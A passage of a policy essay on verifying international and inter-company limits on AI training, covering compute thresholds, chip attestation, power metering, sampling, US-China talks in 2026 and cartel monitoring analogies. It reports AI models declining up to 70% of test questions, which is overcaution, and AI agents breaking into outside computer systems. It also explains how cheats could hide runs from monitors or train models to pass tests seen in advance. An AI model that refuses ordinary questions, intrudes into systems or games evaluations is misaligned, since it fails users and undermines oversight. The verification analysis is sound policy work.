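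Daley assumes that both governments want this warning. This is reasonable if each expects any lead in AI to be small and temporary. But a government that thinks a few months' lead could become permanent would do better to keep its largest runs secret, and only the country behind would want the deal. A real agreement would also need the cooperation of other countries that host many chips, since Chinese or American companies could otherwise rent those chips.

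### What a monitor would look for

The size of a training run is the number of chips, times the calculations each performs per second, times the number of seconds. If the threshold is 10²⁶ calculations and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ a second, roughly what a leading AI chip of 2023 achieved in practice, a cluster of 20,000 chips would cross the threshold in about 145 days. A cluster of 100,000 would take about 29 days.

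The table draws on Daley and on *Verifying International Agreements on AI* for what different kinds of evidence could contribute.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What else it may reveal | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | The largest run that the listed chips could complete in a given time | How much computing the country could mobilise in a crisis, and where | Inspectors can count chips at known sites; nobody can reliably find hidden ones |
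| Power readings | Whether a site is working about as hard as its owner declares | Outages, spare capacity and the timing of large projects | Meters exist, but turning their readings into a reliable count of calculations needs more research |
| Network traffic | Whether chips are working together and, with full analysis, on what | The model, its data and code, unless something filters them out | Partly; nobody has shown how to rule out every undeclared job |
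| Attestation | That a particular chip ran particular software | How often a laboratory runs experiments | Some chips have the basic features, but not security that a rival state would trust |
| Samples of the workload | That a declared run really produced the declared model | The model and the developer's training methods | Needs a trusted computer for the tests and better defences against faked data |

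A chip inventory lets a monitor calculate the most computing a site could do in a given time. A site with only 20,000 chips, for example, cannot complete a run of 10²⁶ calculations in a month. Like the baseline declarations in older treaties, the inventory may be incomplete, and an unlisted building would make every later calculation wrong.

Power readings help the monitor check whether declared work accounts for a site's capacity. If 20,000 chips need about two kilowatts each, a fully busy site should draw about 40 megawatts. A company that declares a quiet month while its site draws that much would need to explain the difference. Measurement error limits this check, as it does at a plutonium plant. At a site with 100,000 chips, a 5% error could hide the work of 5,000 chips, enough to cross the threshold in about 19 months. Across ten such sites, the same error could hide the work of 50,000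 chips, enough to cross it in 58 days, although the developer would have to link the sites.

Traffic between chips is useful evidence because a large training run requires thousands of chips to exchange partial results continually. A network tap copies this traffic so that a computer can compare it with the declared work, but it is hard to show that the cluster did nothing else.

Attestation is a signed record of what hardware or software did. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside a chip, and the chip uses it to sign a record of the software it has loaded. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature without seeing the model. But a long series of these records could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. Combined with data on electricity, hiring and publications, the records might indicate when the next model is due.

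Inspectors can check a sample of a workload by repeating part of it. The developer saves a copy of the partly trained model at intervals and records the data used in between. Inspectors choose some of these stretches at random, repeat the calculations on a computer they trust, and compare the results. If a developer has faked a tenth of the stretches, checking 20 would expose at least one fake 88% of the time, provided the test always works. Real tests are less certain because two honest runs can differ slightly, since chips may add the same numbers in a different order. Inspectors must therefore tolerate small differences, and a cheat can try to hide within that tolerance.

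Sampling also tests only declared runs. Verification must show that the declared work is genuine, that the known data centres did no other large job, and that no large group of chips is running elsewhere.

### What the technical studies assume

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues, mostly at the RAND Corporation, group the possible verification methods into six layers. Three are technical: security features inside chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. Baker and colleagues conclude that a full version of any single layer could verify compliance, so an agreement that used several could still be verified if one failed.

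Baker and colleagues based this conclusion on published research, 18 interviews with experts and their own analysis, in a working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed. They could think of a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified. But engineers have not yet built many of the devices, or attacked them as a determined state would. Until research makes substantial progress, the researchers expect cheats to be able to get round the technical layers.

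The layers may also be less independent than they appear, because the taps and sensors both rely on a small computing cluster, trusted by both governments, to analyse their data. A hidden flaw in that cluster could defeat both layers at once.

Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, so they are one of the few options that governments could begin quickly. Their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If 200 people know and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that somebody does is 87%. If only 20 know, it is 18%. A government could choose those 20 for their loyalty, and anyone who reports to a rival state may face prison for espionage. The large workforce behind a major training run therefore helps the monitor, but this advantage may shrink as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

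In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Ben Harack and colleagues at the University of Oxford were more hopeful about existing technology. They considered several kinds of agreement and thought states could verify many types without speculative breakthroughs. Part of the difference comes from the rules they had in mind, since some rules are much easier to check than others.

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also expect verification to be possible, though for a different reason. They accept that many ideal technical solutions do not exist yet, but argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace them. For example, if no trusted device can report what a cluster is doing, inspectors could live beside it, trace its cables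 and watch engineers install every chip.

This seems right as a claim about engineering. A government willing to admit inspectors to every hall could begin soon, with fairly ordinary equipment. But Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that this access may itself prevent agreement, and the danger is worse for AI than for missiles. American inspectors at Votkinsk could not have taken an SS-25 missile away with them, whereas a finished AI model is a file. One with a trillion internal values would take up about two terabytes, which fits on a wallet-sized drive. Washington accuses Chinese companies of stealing American AI technology, so it is hard to imagine it allowing Chinese engineers near the machines that hold the best American models.

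Scher and Thiergart rely on political will where verification technology is missing, while Baker and colleagues want to reduce that reliance with better technology. Both approaches could fail at present, because the US and Chinese governments trust each other too little to allow close inspection, and nobody has finished the devices that would make it unnecessary.

A monitor might prove that a run stayed below a certain size, or that a model scored below a certain mark on a test of dangerous knowledge. Baker and colleagues point out that somebody still has to work out whether such a rule makes anyone safer.

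### Neither side trusts the other's chips

A signature from a chip is only as trustworthy as the company that made the chip. If the manufacturer kept a copy of the secret key, or built in a way around it, somebody could forge a record showing that 20,000 chips had run weather forecasts all spring. American companies design most of the world's leading AI chips, and Chinese companies are trying to replace them with their own. Each government would have little reason to trust a record signed by the other country's chips.

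Beijing has already expressed that doubt. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" (hidden means of access) in a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any. The regulator may have wanted to steer Chinese buyers towards domestic products, but a government can cite such a fear as a reason to reject a treaty even if it doesn't sincerely hold it.

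Both countries could use security components with published designs that their engineers have examined. They would then need to scan a finished chip and confirm that it matches the design, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. Manufacturers would also have to adopt the components, and owners might have to replace the millions of insecure chips they already have.

Another approach is to leave the chips unmodified and attach monitoring devices that both sides have inspected, following the example of the warhead detector that Britain and Norway built together. This could be quicker because it works with existing hardware. It also fits Vaynman's point that older, cruder instruments can be easier to agree on. A power meter provides much less information than a chip's own records, but two teams that distrust each other can take it apart and understand every component. The two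 sides would still need someone to guard the meter after inspecting it.

### The threshold gets out of date

A compute threshold gives warning of a dangerous model only while training one takes more calculations than the threshold. Suppose developers learn each year to train an equally capable model with half as many calculations. After three years, a model that once took 10²⁶ calculations would take an eighth as many, and a developer could train it below the threshold without telling anyone.

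Lowering the threshold as methods improve is the obvious remedy, but it makes undeclared runs harder to find. At the site with 100,000 chips and a measurement error of 5%, a run hidden within that error would take 19 months to reach the original threshold, 72 days to reach an eighth of it, and less than six days to reach the limit of 10²⁴ calculations in the draft treaty by Scher and his colleagues. The methods Baker and colleagues describe are for work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, so they would not suit a limit that low well.

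A lower threshold would also cover more universities and smaller companies, each with its own secrets. And the governments would have to agree on who could lower it. If every change needed a vote in the US Senate, the threshold would probably lag years behind the technology.

AI can improve without a new training run. Reasoning models can solve harder problems when they use more computing power on each answer, so an operator can get better performance from a finished model by running it on more chips. Daley therefore defends the threshold only as a practical near-term indicator, and says that what the parties monitor will have to change as the technology does.

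### A finding may come too late

If inspectors find forbidden drones, the owner can destroy them in front of witnesses, but deleting a trained AI model in public doesn't prove it is gone, because the developer may have kept a copy elsewhere. Daley therefore says that a system that detects an illegal training run only after someone has copied the model provides information too late to serve as a warning.

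Speed matters more here than in most arms control. If the monitor receives a report once a month, and a dispute over access can last another 24 days, as it could under the 2015 deal with Iran, a violation might continue for 54 days before anyone saw inside the building. An illegal run on 20,000 chips would take about three months, which leaves time to act, but one on 100,000 chips would have ended weeks before the inspection. The monitor would therefore have the least warning about the most powerful clusters, which a government would most want to watch.

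Daley proposes collecting attestations throughout training, handling challenges quickly, and preparing a series of responses, such as closer inspection or the loss of access to the other country's market. These responses might deter a government that values the market, but they would be less effective against one that believed the finished model would make the market unimportant.

### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

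Daley's central argument is that these difficulties make each other worse. China might refuse to hand over records of chip failures, for example, because they would show how reliable its computing would be in a war. Without them, American analysts would be less certain that no undeclared run was under way. Congressional opponents of the agreement could then use that doubt to demand a log of every job on every large cluster. Beijing would see the demand as proof that Washington had wanted intelligence all along, and would restrict its data further.

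AI can speed up this loop. As Vaynman warned, software better at finding violations is also better at extracting secrets, so the host has a reason to share less. Meanwhile, developers find more efficient training methods, so the monitor has a reason to ask for more detail. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, each gain in detection may bring a larger loss of secrets, until no amount of access satisfies both sides.

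The loop is a prediction based on analogy, because nobody has yet negotiated an agreement like this. The test ban talks offer some support, since opponents emphasized the theory that a cavity could muffle an explosion and demanded more inspections because of it. The talks on intermediate-range missiles moved in the opposite direction. They began with demands for access anywhere and ended with an x-ray machine at a factory gate, partly because the Americans feared inspectors too. So negotiators can escape the loop if both sides fear access and can find a measurement that reveals little beyond what they need to verify.

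Daley wants the same property in AI monitoring and calls it filterability. It extends Vaynman's demonstrable control from what a single sensor collects to what the whole monitoring system keeps and passes on. Researchers have measured and reduced information leakage in six narrow verification tasks. Protecting a national network of data centres against a foreign intelligence service is much harder, and Daley says that whether anyone can do it is conjecture.

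Daley also wants teams of specialists to attack the proposed systems before a treaty depends on them, using assumptions about a cheat's abilities that both sides have already accepted. A senator who thought of a way to evade the rules could still object, but supporters might be able to answer with a test result. He expects such measures only to slow the loop, and they require both governments to trust the testers.

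### The talks from May to September 2026

The governments have not begun to negotiate anything like Daley's rule. Trump visited Beijing in May, and around that time his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Bessent did not think there would be such talks if China were ahead.

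On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Journalists including Lim and Kok (2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*) reported that the American side proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that threatened national security. Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September.

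Each government published its own account of the results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the White House wording, which announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss "risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange "by November 2026". The White House also announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), is almost the same, but refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", a next exchange "in November 2026" and a channel "for AI incidents".

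The matching paragraphs are the strongest evidence of what the two sides agreed. Neither government published a limit, a duty to declare anything or a right to inspect. They also didn't define an incident or make clear what notice each side would give, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

The two governments gave different accounts even of what they had agreed to call the technology. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported, and kept using its own. The disagreement is trivial, but it shows why outsiders should be careful with one government's account of what the other accepted.

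On 28 September the Chinese commerce ministry added that Bessent and He would lead the dialogue within the existing trade talks, and that the first session had already taken place, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Using an established forum probably helped the two sides begin quickly, but it also means that a dispute over tariffs could interrupt talks about AI accidents. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

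The two governments disagreed about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called it an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone and wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing the technology (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

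Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before setting up even a simple alert system, both governments would need rules requiring their own AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government told the other, and probably employ technical staff to handle the messages. He thought a likely trigger for an alert would be an AI agent, a system that acts on its own over many steps, breaking into computers in the other country. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face and an Australian government data portal.

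### Shenzhen and the chip rule

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the next Trump–Xi meeting, in Shenzhen, to produce an exchange of good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in control of them, and a direct channel for serious incidents. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also warned against "illusions about the differences" between the countries. Exchanging test methods would be a modest step towards the joint technical work that Daley wants, but Bessent was describing one side's expectations, not an agreed plan.

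Six days later the alert mechanism was still not working, and senior officials were relying mostly on direct contact, according to Reuters, cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The same article says the US State Department had announced a declaration on protecting AI supply chains on 15 November with nine partners, including Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories promised to work together against theft and smuggling of AI technology. China objected to "closed, exclusive groupings".

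On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. It requires licences for shipments of these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met, and that the Chinese commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures.

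In the Chinese account of that meeting, Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control" (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). On the same day Trump told the other leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

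Bessent was more specific on 20 November, when he told the American broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement released after the talks included this. Such an agreement would go further than the understanding Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

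Trump said that day that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, though in September he had been reluctant to add any. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody announced what the guardrails would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them.

Relations had worsened again by the end of November. On 30 November, three US government departments and agencies warned American companies of growing risks in China, and the next day Beijing accused Washington of "malicious smearing", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

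### How each position reads the talks

So far the two governments have promised to talk and to warn each other, but they have not agreed on limits or ways of checking them. The only exception is the reported understanding on military decisions, which starts with a limit.

People who want verification first can welcome the alert channel and the exchange of test methods as a small beginning, but the channel provides no way to check whether a message is true. If a Chinese AI agent shut down an American hospital, Beijing might call at once to say that nobody had ordered the attack, and Washington would need some way to decide whether to believe it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks a hotline would be useful but says it is unclear how either government could assure the other that such an incident was not deliberate.

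That gap could provide a first verification task much smaller than Daley's. The two governments could agree that, after a serious incident, the responsible country would hand over protected records of the instructions the agent received and the steps it took. This would concern one event instead of a whole national computing industry. Each government would still need a way to trust the other's records, and would probably refuse to hand them over if the agent belonged to its military.

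Those who would settle the limits first can point to the rule on military decisions, but like the 1961 statement on disarmament, it leaves the hard questions open. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, and they still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough. An officer who approves a computer's target list every few seconds is involved in some sense, but satellite images would not show whether he had read it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to depend on the machine's recommendations.

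The chip rule is not an agreement, but it comes closest to relying on what each side can do for itself, because Washington can restrict sales without asking Beijing for access. But the rule may leave American analysts knowing less in the long run. A Chinese company that rents American chips in Malaysia leaves records with a foreign data centre, and the United States has some influence over that data centre because the centre needs American chips. If the company moves its work to Chinese chips in China, analysts lose those records and much of the sales data behind any chip inventory. Bessent says Chinese buyers have ordered few of the American chips they can still get because China is building its own chip industry, which he thinks is many years behind.

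This suggests a possible trade that neither government has proposed. Baker and colleagues argue that the United States might not need blanket export bans if exporters could verify how customers used their chips. China could receive better chips in return for accepting monitoring of them. However, only the buyer would be monitored, much as safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty applied mainly to countries without nuclear weapons. Beijing also already suspects that American chips send information back to the United States.

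At present, the talks best fit the view that verification is rarely the real obstacle, because neither government has publicly proposed a limit for inspectors to check. Trump says that whoever wins in AI wins overall (reported by CBS News and repeated in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said after the September summit that China was close enough to believe it could catch up, and that the summit's small results might be close to the most the relationship could support. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

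Similarly, Dulles thought in 1955 that the United States should not bargain away a race it expected to do well in. Chan thinks that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to hold talks, and Bessent's remark in May suggests the same. But a leading country that is willing to talk may still reject Daley's rule, which would give the country behind advance notice of every large run.

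Verification would not be easy even if the two governments changed their minds. Satellites could replace inspectors in the talks on missile launchers, but nothing comparable exists for AI training runs. If an accident next year persuaded Washington and Beijing that they needed a limit, they could write one in a few days, but the only verification methods ready to use would be the most intrusive ones.

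## How rival companies agree to be checked

Companies may also want a limit that none of them trusts the others to keep. An AI company that delays a model for more safety testing can lose customers to one that doesn't, much as Arden would fall behind if it alone cut production. AI companies have little experience of checking each other, but companies in other industries have a lot. Some of the best evidence on how rivals monitor each other comes from price-fixing cartels, groups of competitors that agree to charge more or to divide up customers. Cartels are illegal in most countries because they overcharge buyers, so a cartel can't take a cheating member to court. Its members have to check each other and enforce the deal themselves, as states do.

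### How cartels live with cheating

Suppose three companies can make a chemical for $6 a kilo and agree to sell it for $10. Any of them could secretly offer a customer a price of $9.50 and earn $3.50 on every kilo it took from the others. A company whose sales fall from 100 tonnes to 80 won't know whether a rival has undercut it or customers are buying less. If it retaliates when demand has fallen, it starts a price war even though no rival broke the agreement.

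A company whose sales have fallen from 100 tonnes to 80 can use total industry sales to check whether it has lost business to rivals, without seeing any rival's books. If the total has fallen from 300 tonnes to 240, the company still has its third of the market and no reason to complain. If the total is still 300, at least one rival has taken sales from it.

The cartels reviewed in *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) lasted about five years on average, though many collapsed within a year and some lasted decades. Many economists had expected secret price cuts to destroy cartels quickly, but new competitors and failure to agree on new terms ended more of them than cheating did.

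Levenstein and Suslow's *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010) covers 81 international cartels that American or European authorities caught since 1990. These lasted 8.1 years on average. Of the 79 whose ending could be classified, only six broke up mainly because of cheating. That probably understates the problem of cheating, because the authorities ended almost 80% of the cartels and some members reported a cartel only once it had stopped working. Shell, for example, reported a wax cartel in March 2005, a month after its members failed to agree on prices. The sample also leaves out cartels that nobody caught, including those that collapsed too quickly to attract attention.

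About a third of these cartels had a way to compensate members whose sales differed from their agreed shares, and these were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up, but retaliation may not have been the cause, since a cartel with more cheating has more to retaliate against. *Cartel Duration and Endogenous Private Monitoring and Communication* tries to deal with this kind of problem in a study of 135 European cartels. A simple comparison found no significant link between how long a cartel lasted and whether its members combined data exchange with compensation. Once the study corrected for which cartels chose to combine the two, the results were consistent with the combination making cartels last longer.

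### The Sugar Institute

In January 1928, 14 of the 15 companies refining cane sugar in the United States formed a trade association called the Sugar Institute. *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange* (Genesove and Mullin, 1999) reconstructs how it worked from court testimony and the notes of a refinery vice president, which are fairly candid because he wrote them for about six colleagues.

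Members of the Institute promised to announce their prices openly and give no secret discounts, though the Institute did not set prices or quotas. Other rules addressed ways of hiding a discount. For example, a sugar broker could not be affiliated with a warehouse that stored sugar, because he could favour a customer by not charging for storage.

Refiners sent their production and delivery figures to the Institute's staff, who added them up and gave back only the totals. Each refiner could then work out its share and see whether it was falling. Because the staff kept individual figures confidential, companies were willing to submit numbers they would not have shown to a competitor.

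The refiners were less willing to share sales figures, which would have been more useful for catching secret discounts, and shared them only briefly. The largest refiners were the most reluctant. When the founders discussed making members file whatever reports the Institute asked for, one company, Arbuckle Brothers, refused. The founders then agreed that no reporting plan would bind a company that had not approved it.

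The Institute's investigators searched customers' records for secret discounts, but the Institute never audited the statistics that members reported. Even so, Genesove and Mullin found no sign of false reports except on undelivered contracts. A refiner that lied about its production would have had to make the lie fit what brokers, customers and sellers of raw sugar already knew.

Within a year, a standard index of how far prices exceed costs had doubled. The US Justice Department sued in 1931, and the members dissolved the Institute after losing in the Supreme Court in 1936.

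### The consultancy that kept the figures

In 1971 three European producers of organic peroxides, chemicals used to make plastics and rubber, signed a contract to preserve their market shares and coordinate price increases. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 10 December 2003* (2003) describes how an independent body monitored their detailed sales data. From 1993 that body was AC-Treuhand, a consultancy in Zurich.

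*Liability for Aiding and Abetting in EU Competition Cases* (Caruso and Sakkers, 2008) quotes the Commission's list of what AC-Treuhand did. It collected the producers' sales figures, arranged audits of them, and calculated each producer's "pluses and minuses", the gaps between its actual and agreed shares. It printed the agreed shares on pink and red paper, which was easy to tell from other documents and could not leave its offices. It kept the 1971 contract in its safe. When the producers quarrelled, it moderated and encouraged them to compromise.

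If a producer entitled to 40% of a market worth €250 million a year sold 42%, it would be €5 million over its share and might have to compensate the others or give up some customers. Nobody had to prove it had cheated, because the same correction applied whether it had secretly cut its prices or a customer had unexpectedly ordered more. This avoided much of the trouble that false alarms cause when every breach leads to an accusation.

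The peroxides cartel lasted 29 years, but one unusually durable case isn't enough to determine how much of that was due to its monitoring. AC-Treuhand could measure how far each producer had strayed from its quota, but it could not make the producers agree on quotas, and the cartel ended in 1999 after they failed to do so.

AI companies could use similar methods for a lawful purpose. Each could send records of its computing to an outsider, who would tell the other companies only whether it had kept to its limit. They would agree beforehand which records to send and when, so a missing record would stand out. If a company used 104 units of computing in a quarter when its allowance was 100, its allowance for the next quarter might be cut to 96.

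Small corrections like this suit breaches that are small and reversible. A refiner that undercut its rivals gained some customers for a while, but an AI company that secretly trained a far more capable model would still have the model after its allowance was reduced. False reports would also be harder to catch, because an AI company's customers and suppliers know much less about its training runs than sugar brokers knew about refiners' sales.

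### What AI companies have agreed to

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. They published the results that August. Anthropic reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were too willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI reported that in one test of factual accuracy, Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while its own models answered more often and made more mistakes.

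OpenAI and Anthropic could publish embarrassing results about each other without revealing much, because neither had seen the other's training data or unreleased models. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to its models for breaking the terms of use, but said that access for safety testing would continue. Neither company was required to act on the other's findings.

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access inside the company, whether or not its competitors did the same. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. An evaluator who works inside a company can examine a model before its release and see how managers respond to a warning. But because the company gives this access voluntarily, it can presumably choose the evaluator and end the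 arrangement, which gives an evaluator who wants to stay a reason to be tactful.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

Only the 2025 tests produced results that outsiders could read. The September announcements promised access, so their value depends on what the evaluators and auditors find and whether they can publish it.

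Some laws already require audits or let a government carry them out. Since July 2023, employers in New York City have had to get a yearly independent bias audit before using certain software to screen job applicants, and publish a summary of it. The law penalises employers for skipping the audit but does not make them stop using software that does badly in it. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software is covered.

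Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from companies that make general-purpose AI models, appoint independent experts, and get access to a model, including its source code. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine these companies. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, by contrast, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and describe their use of outside assessors, but does not require them to hire any.

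| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | What the checker sees | Who learns the result | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI–Anthropic tests, 2025 | The two companies, which test each other | Released models, with some safeguards off | The public | Criticism |
| Embedded evaluators, pledged in 2026 | Presumably the company | Work inside the company, on terms it accepts | Depends on those terms | No legal penalty under the pledge |
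| White House accord | Presumably the company | Internal controls | Presumably the board | No legal penalty under the accord |
| New York City hiring law | The employer or its software supplier | Selection rates by sex and race | The public, in summary | Publicity; fines are for a missing audit |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Documents and, if necessary, the model and its code | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets | Orders to fix or withdraw the model; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

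Checkers depend most on the company's goodwill in the voluntary arrangements. AC-Treuhand's clients also chose and paid it, but all the producers relied on it, so favouring one would have angered the others. An auditor who works for only one AI company has no other client to object if it favours that company. Rival companies could change this by jointly appointing one auditor for all of them.

### Running a test on data nobody shows

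Evaluators normally get only "black-box access" to a model, according to Harack (2026) in *AI Verification*. They can question the model and read its answers, but can't examine its training data, methods or weights (the internal values that make up the finished model). Companies fear that closer access would expose the ideas that give them an advantage.

The evaluator may have secrets as well. A test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon may contain dangerous knowledge. A company that saw the questions in advance could train its model to pass the test without making it safer.

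The non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI systems) and Anthropic demonstrated a way to protect both sides' secrets. The parties first inspected the code that would carry out the check. Because they can read every line, they can confirm that the program keeps and sends only the agreed result. They then ran it on private data from more than one organisation, without the organisations having to show each other their data.

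This kind of check can use confidential computing, a feature of some recent chips that lets them work on data while hiding it from others. Harack thinks this would work at scale today for commercial models, but that no one should assume it could protect state secrets, because its designers did not build it to withstand a determined attack by a country such as the United States or China.

A company might also run the approved code on the wrong data. As a longer-term answer, Harack proposes that the company's hardware produce cryptographic commitments as it runs, which act as fingerprints of its data and calculations without revealing either. Later, in a secure data centre that both sides oversee, the checker would confirm that the data the company submitted matched the fingerprints, and then run the tests. If the company had altered a record in the meantime, its fingerprint would no longer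 match. But this method can't reveal work done on hardware that doesn't produce fingerprints.

The answers can also reveal more than the parties intend. One yes-or-no answer about the size of a company's training data reveals little, but the answers to twenty well-chosen questions can identify any whole number between one and a million. The companies therefore need to agree on how many questions an evaluator may ask, as well as on the code.

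The demonstration is good evidence that cooperative parties can run a check without pooling their secrets, but weaker evidence about a company that wants to cheat, because Anthropic had agreed to take part. Harack identifies a commercial reason for honest companies to adopt the method. One system of checks might satisfy customers, regulators and international agreements, and so cost less than separate ones.

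### When checking becomes collusion

An agreement to slow down can look like a cartel. If three AI companies promise each other not to release a more capable model for six months, their customers have fewer products to choose from, and the companies may save billions of dollars on computing. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a rule that barred members of an engineers' association from competing on price. The association argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that the association could not defend a limit on competition by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

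Safety tests are much easier to defend under antitrust law than a joint delay, since a company can admit an evaluator without promising its rivals anything about prices or release dates. The form of the shared information also matters. In 1921 the Supreme Court ruled against lumber companies whose association sent every member the price and buyer in each sale. Four years later it allowed another association that summarised its members' reports and made the summaries available to outsiders. An AI auditor who publishes only whether each company passed a safety test is closer to the second association. But the Court ruled against the main activities of the Sugar Institute, another trade association, even though it also circulated totals.

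The auditor could also be liable. The Commission fined AC-Treuhand only €1,000 in the peroxides case, partly because it was unusual to penalise a consultancy. The Court of First Instance of the European Communities confirmed in *A consultancy firm which has contributed to the implementation of a cartel* (2008) that a firm can share responsibility for a cartel even if it sells nothing in that market. In a later case about additives for plastics, the Commission imposed two fines of €174,000 each. AC-Treuhand appealed, and the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015) that its services were directly linked to negotiating and monitoring the producers' obligations. AC-Treuhand knew what the cartels were for, so the ruling does not put an ordinary safety evaluator at risk, but an evaluator who helped companies agree on a joint delay and then monitored it would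 face more legal risk.

Informal approval from officials may not protect companies from an antitrust suit. Before the sugar refiners formed their institute, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division told them that he had no objection, but warned that the government might still prosecute later. The government sued about three years after the institute started. It is safer for a government to set the limit itself, so that companies are obeying a law instead of making a deal with each other. This is one reason for the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" to want the US government involved.

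### When a government can insist

A government that can compel access partly solves the problem of mutual consent. No company can veto the reporting plan as Arbuckle Brothers did, and a company that would accept an auditor only if its rivals did too no longer has to wait for them. The government can also punish companies that refuse, a power that neither the September pledges nor the accord gives an auditor.

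Trade secrets are still a problem, because a company has to trust officials not to leak what they learn. It may ask a court to limit what officials can see. Officials also depend on the company's engineers to explain complex systems. The private testing methods that Harack describes would therefore still be useful. A company forced to admit an inspector will probably hide less if it doesn't think a competitor will benefit from the inspection.

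The authorities also have to know where to look. The European Commission could inspect companies' offices throughout the 29 years of the peroxides cartel. Akzo, the largest producer, reported the cartel first and so paid no fine. Atofina, which cooperated later, paid €43.47 million. After the US government offered automatic leniency in 1993 to the first company to come forward before an investigation, applications rose from about one a year to two a month.

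Leniency for companies that confess works well against cartels because several companies know about the same crime, and each worries that another will report it first. An AI company that hides a training run on its own has no partner that could report it. A government would have to offer protection or rewards to employees instead, so the number of people who know about a violation would matter again.

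Companies outside an agreement also limit what compulsion can achieve. The producers of vitamin B6 abandoned their cartel after Chinese companies raised their share of the world market from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993. American AI companies might likewise abandon a limit they had all kept if developers elsewhere caught up. The US government can order American companies to admit inspectors, but it needs the Chinese government's consent to send inspectors to their Chinese competitors.
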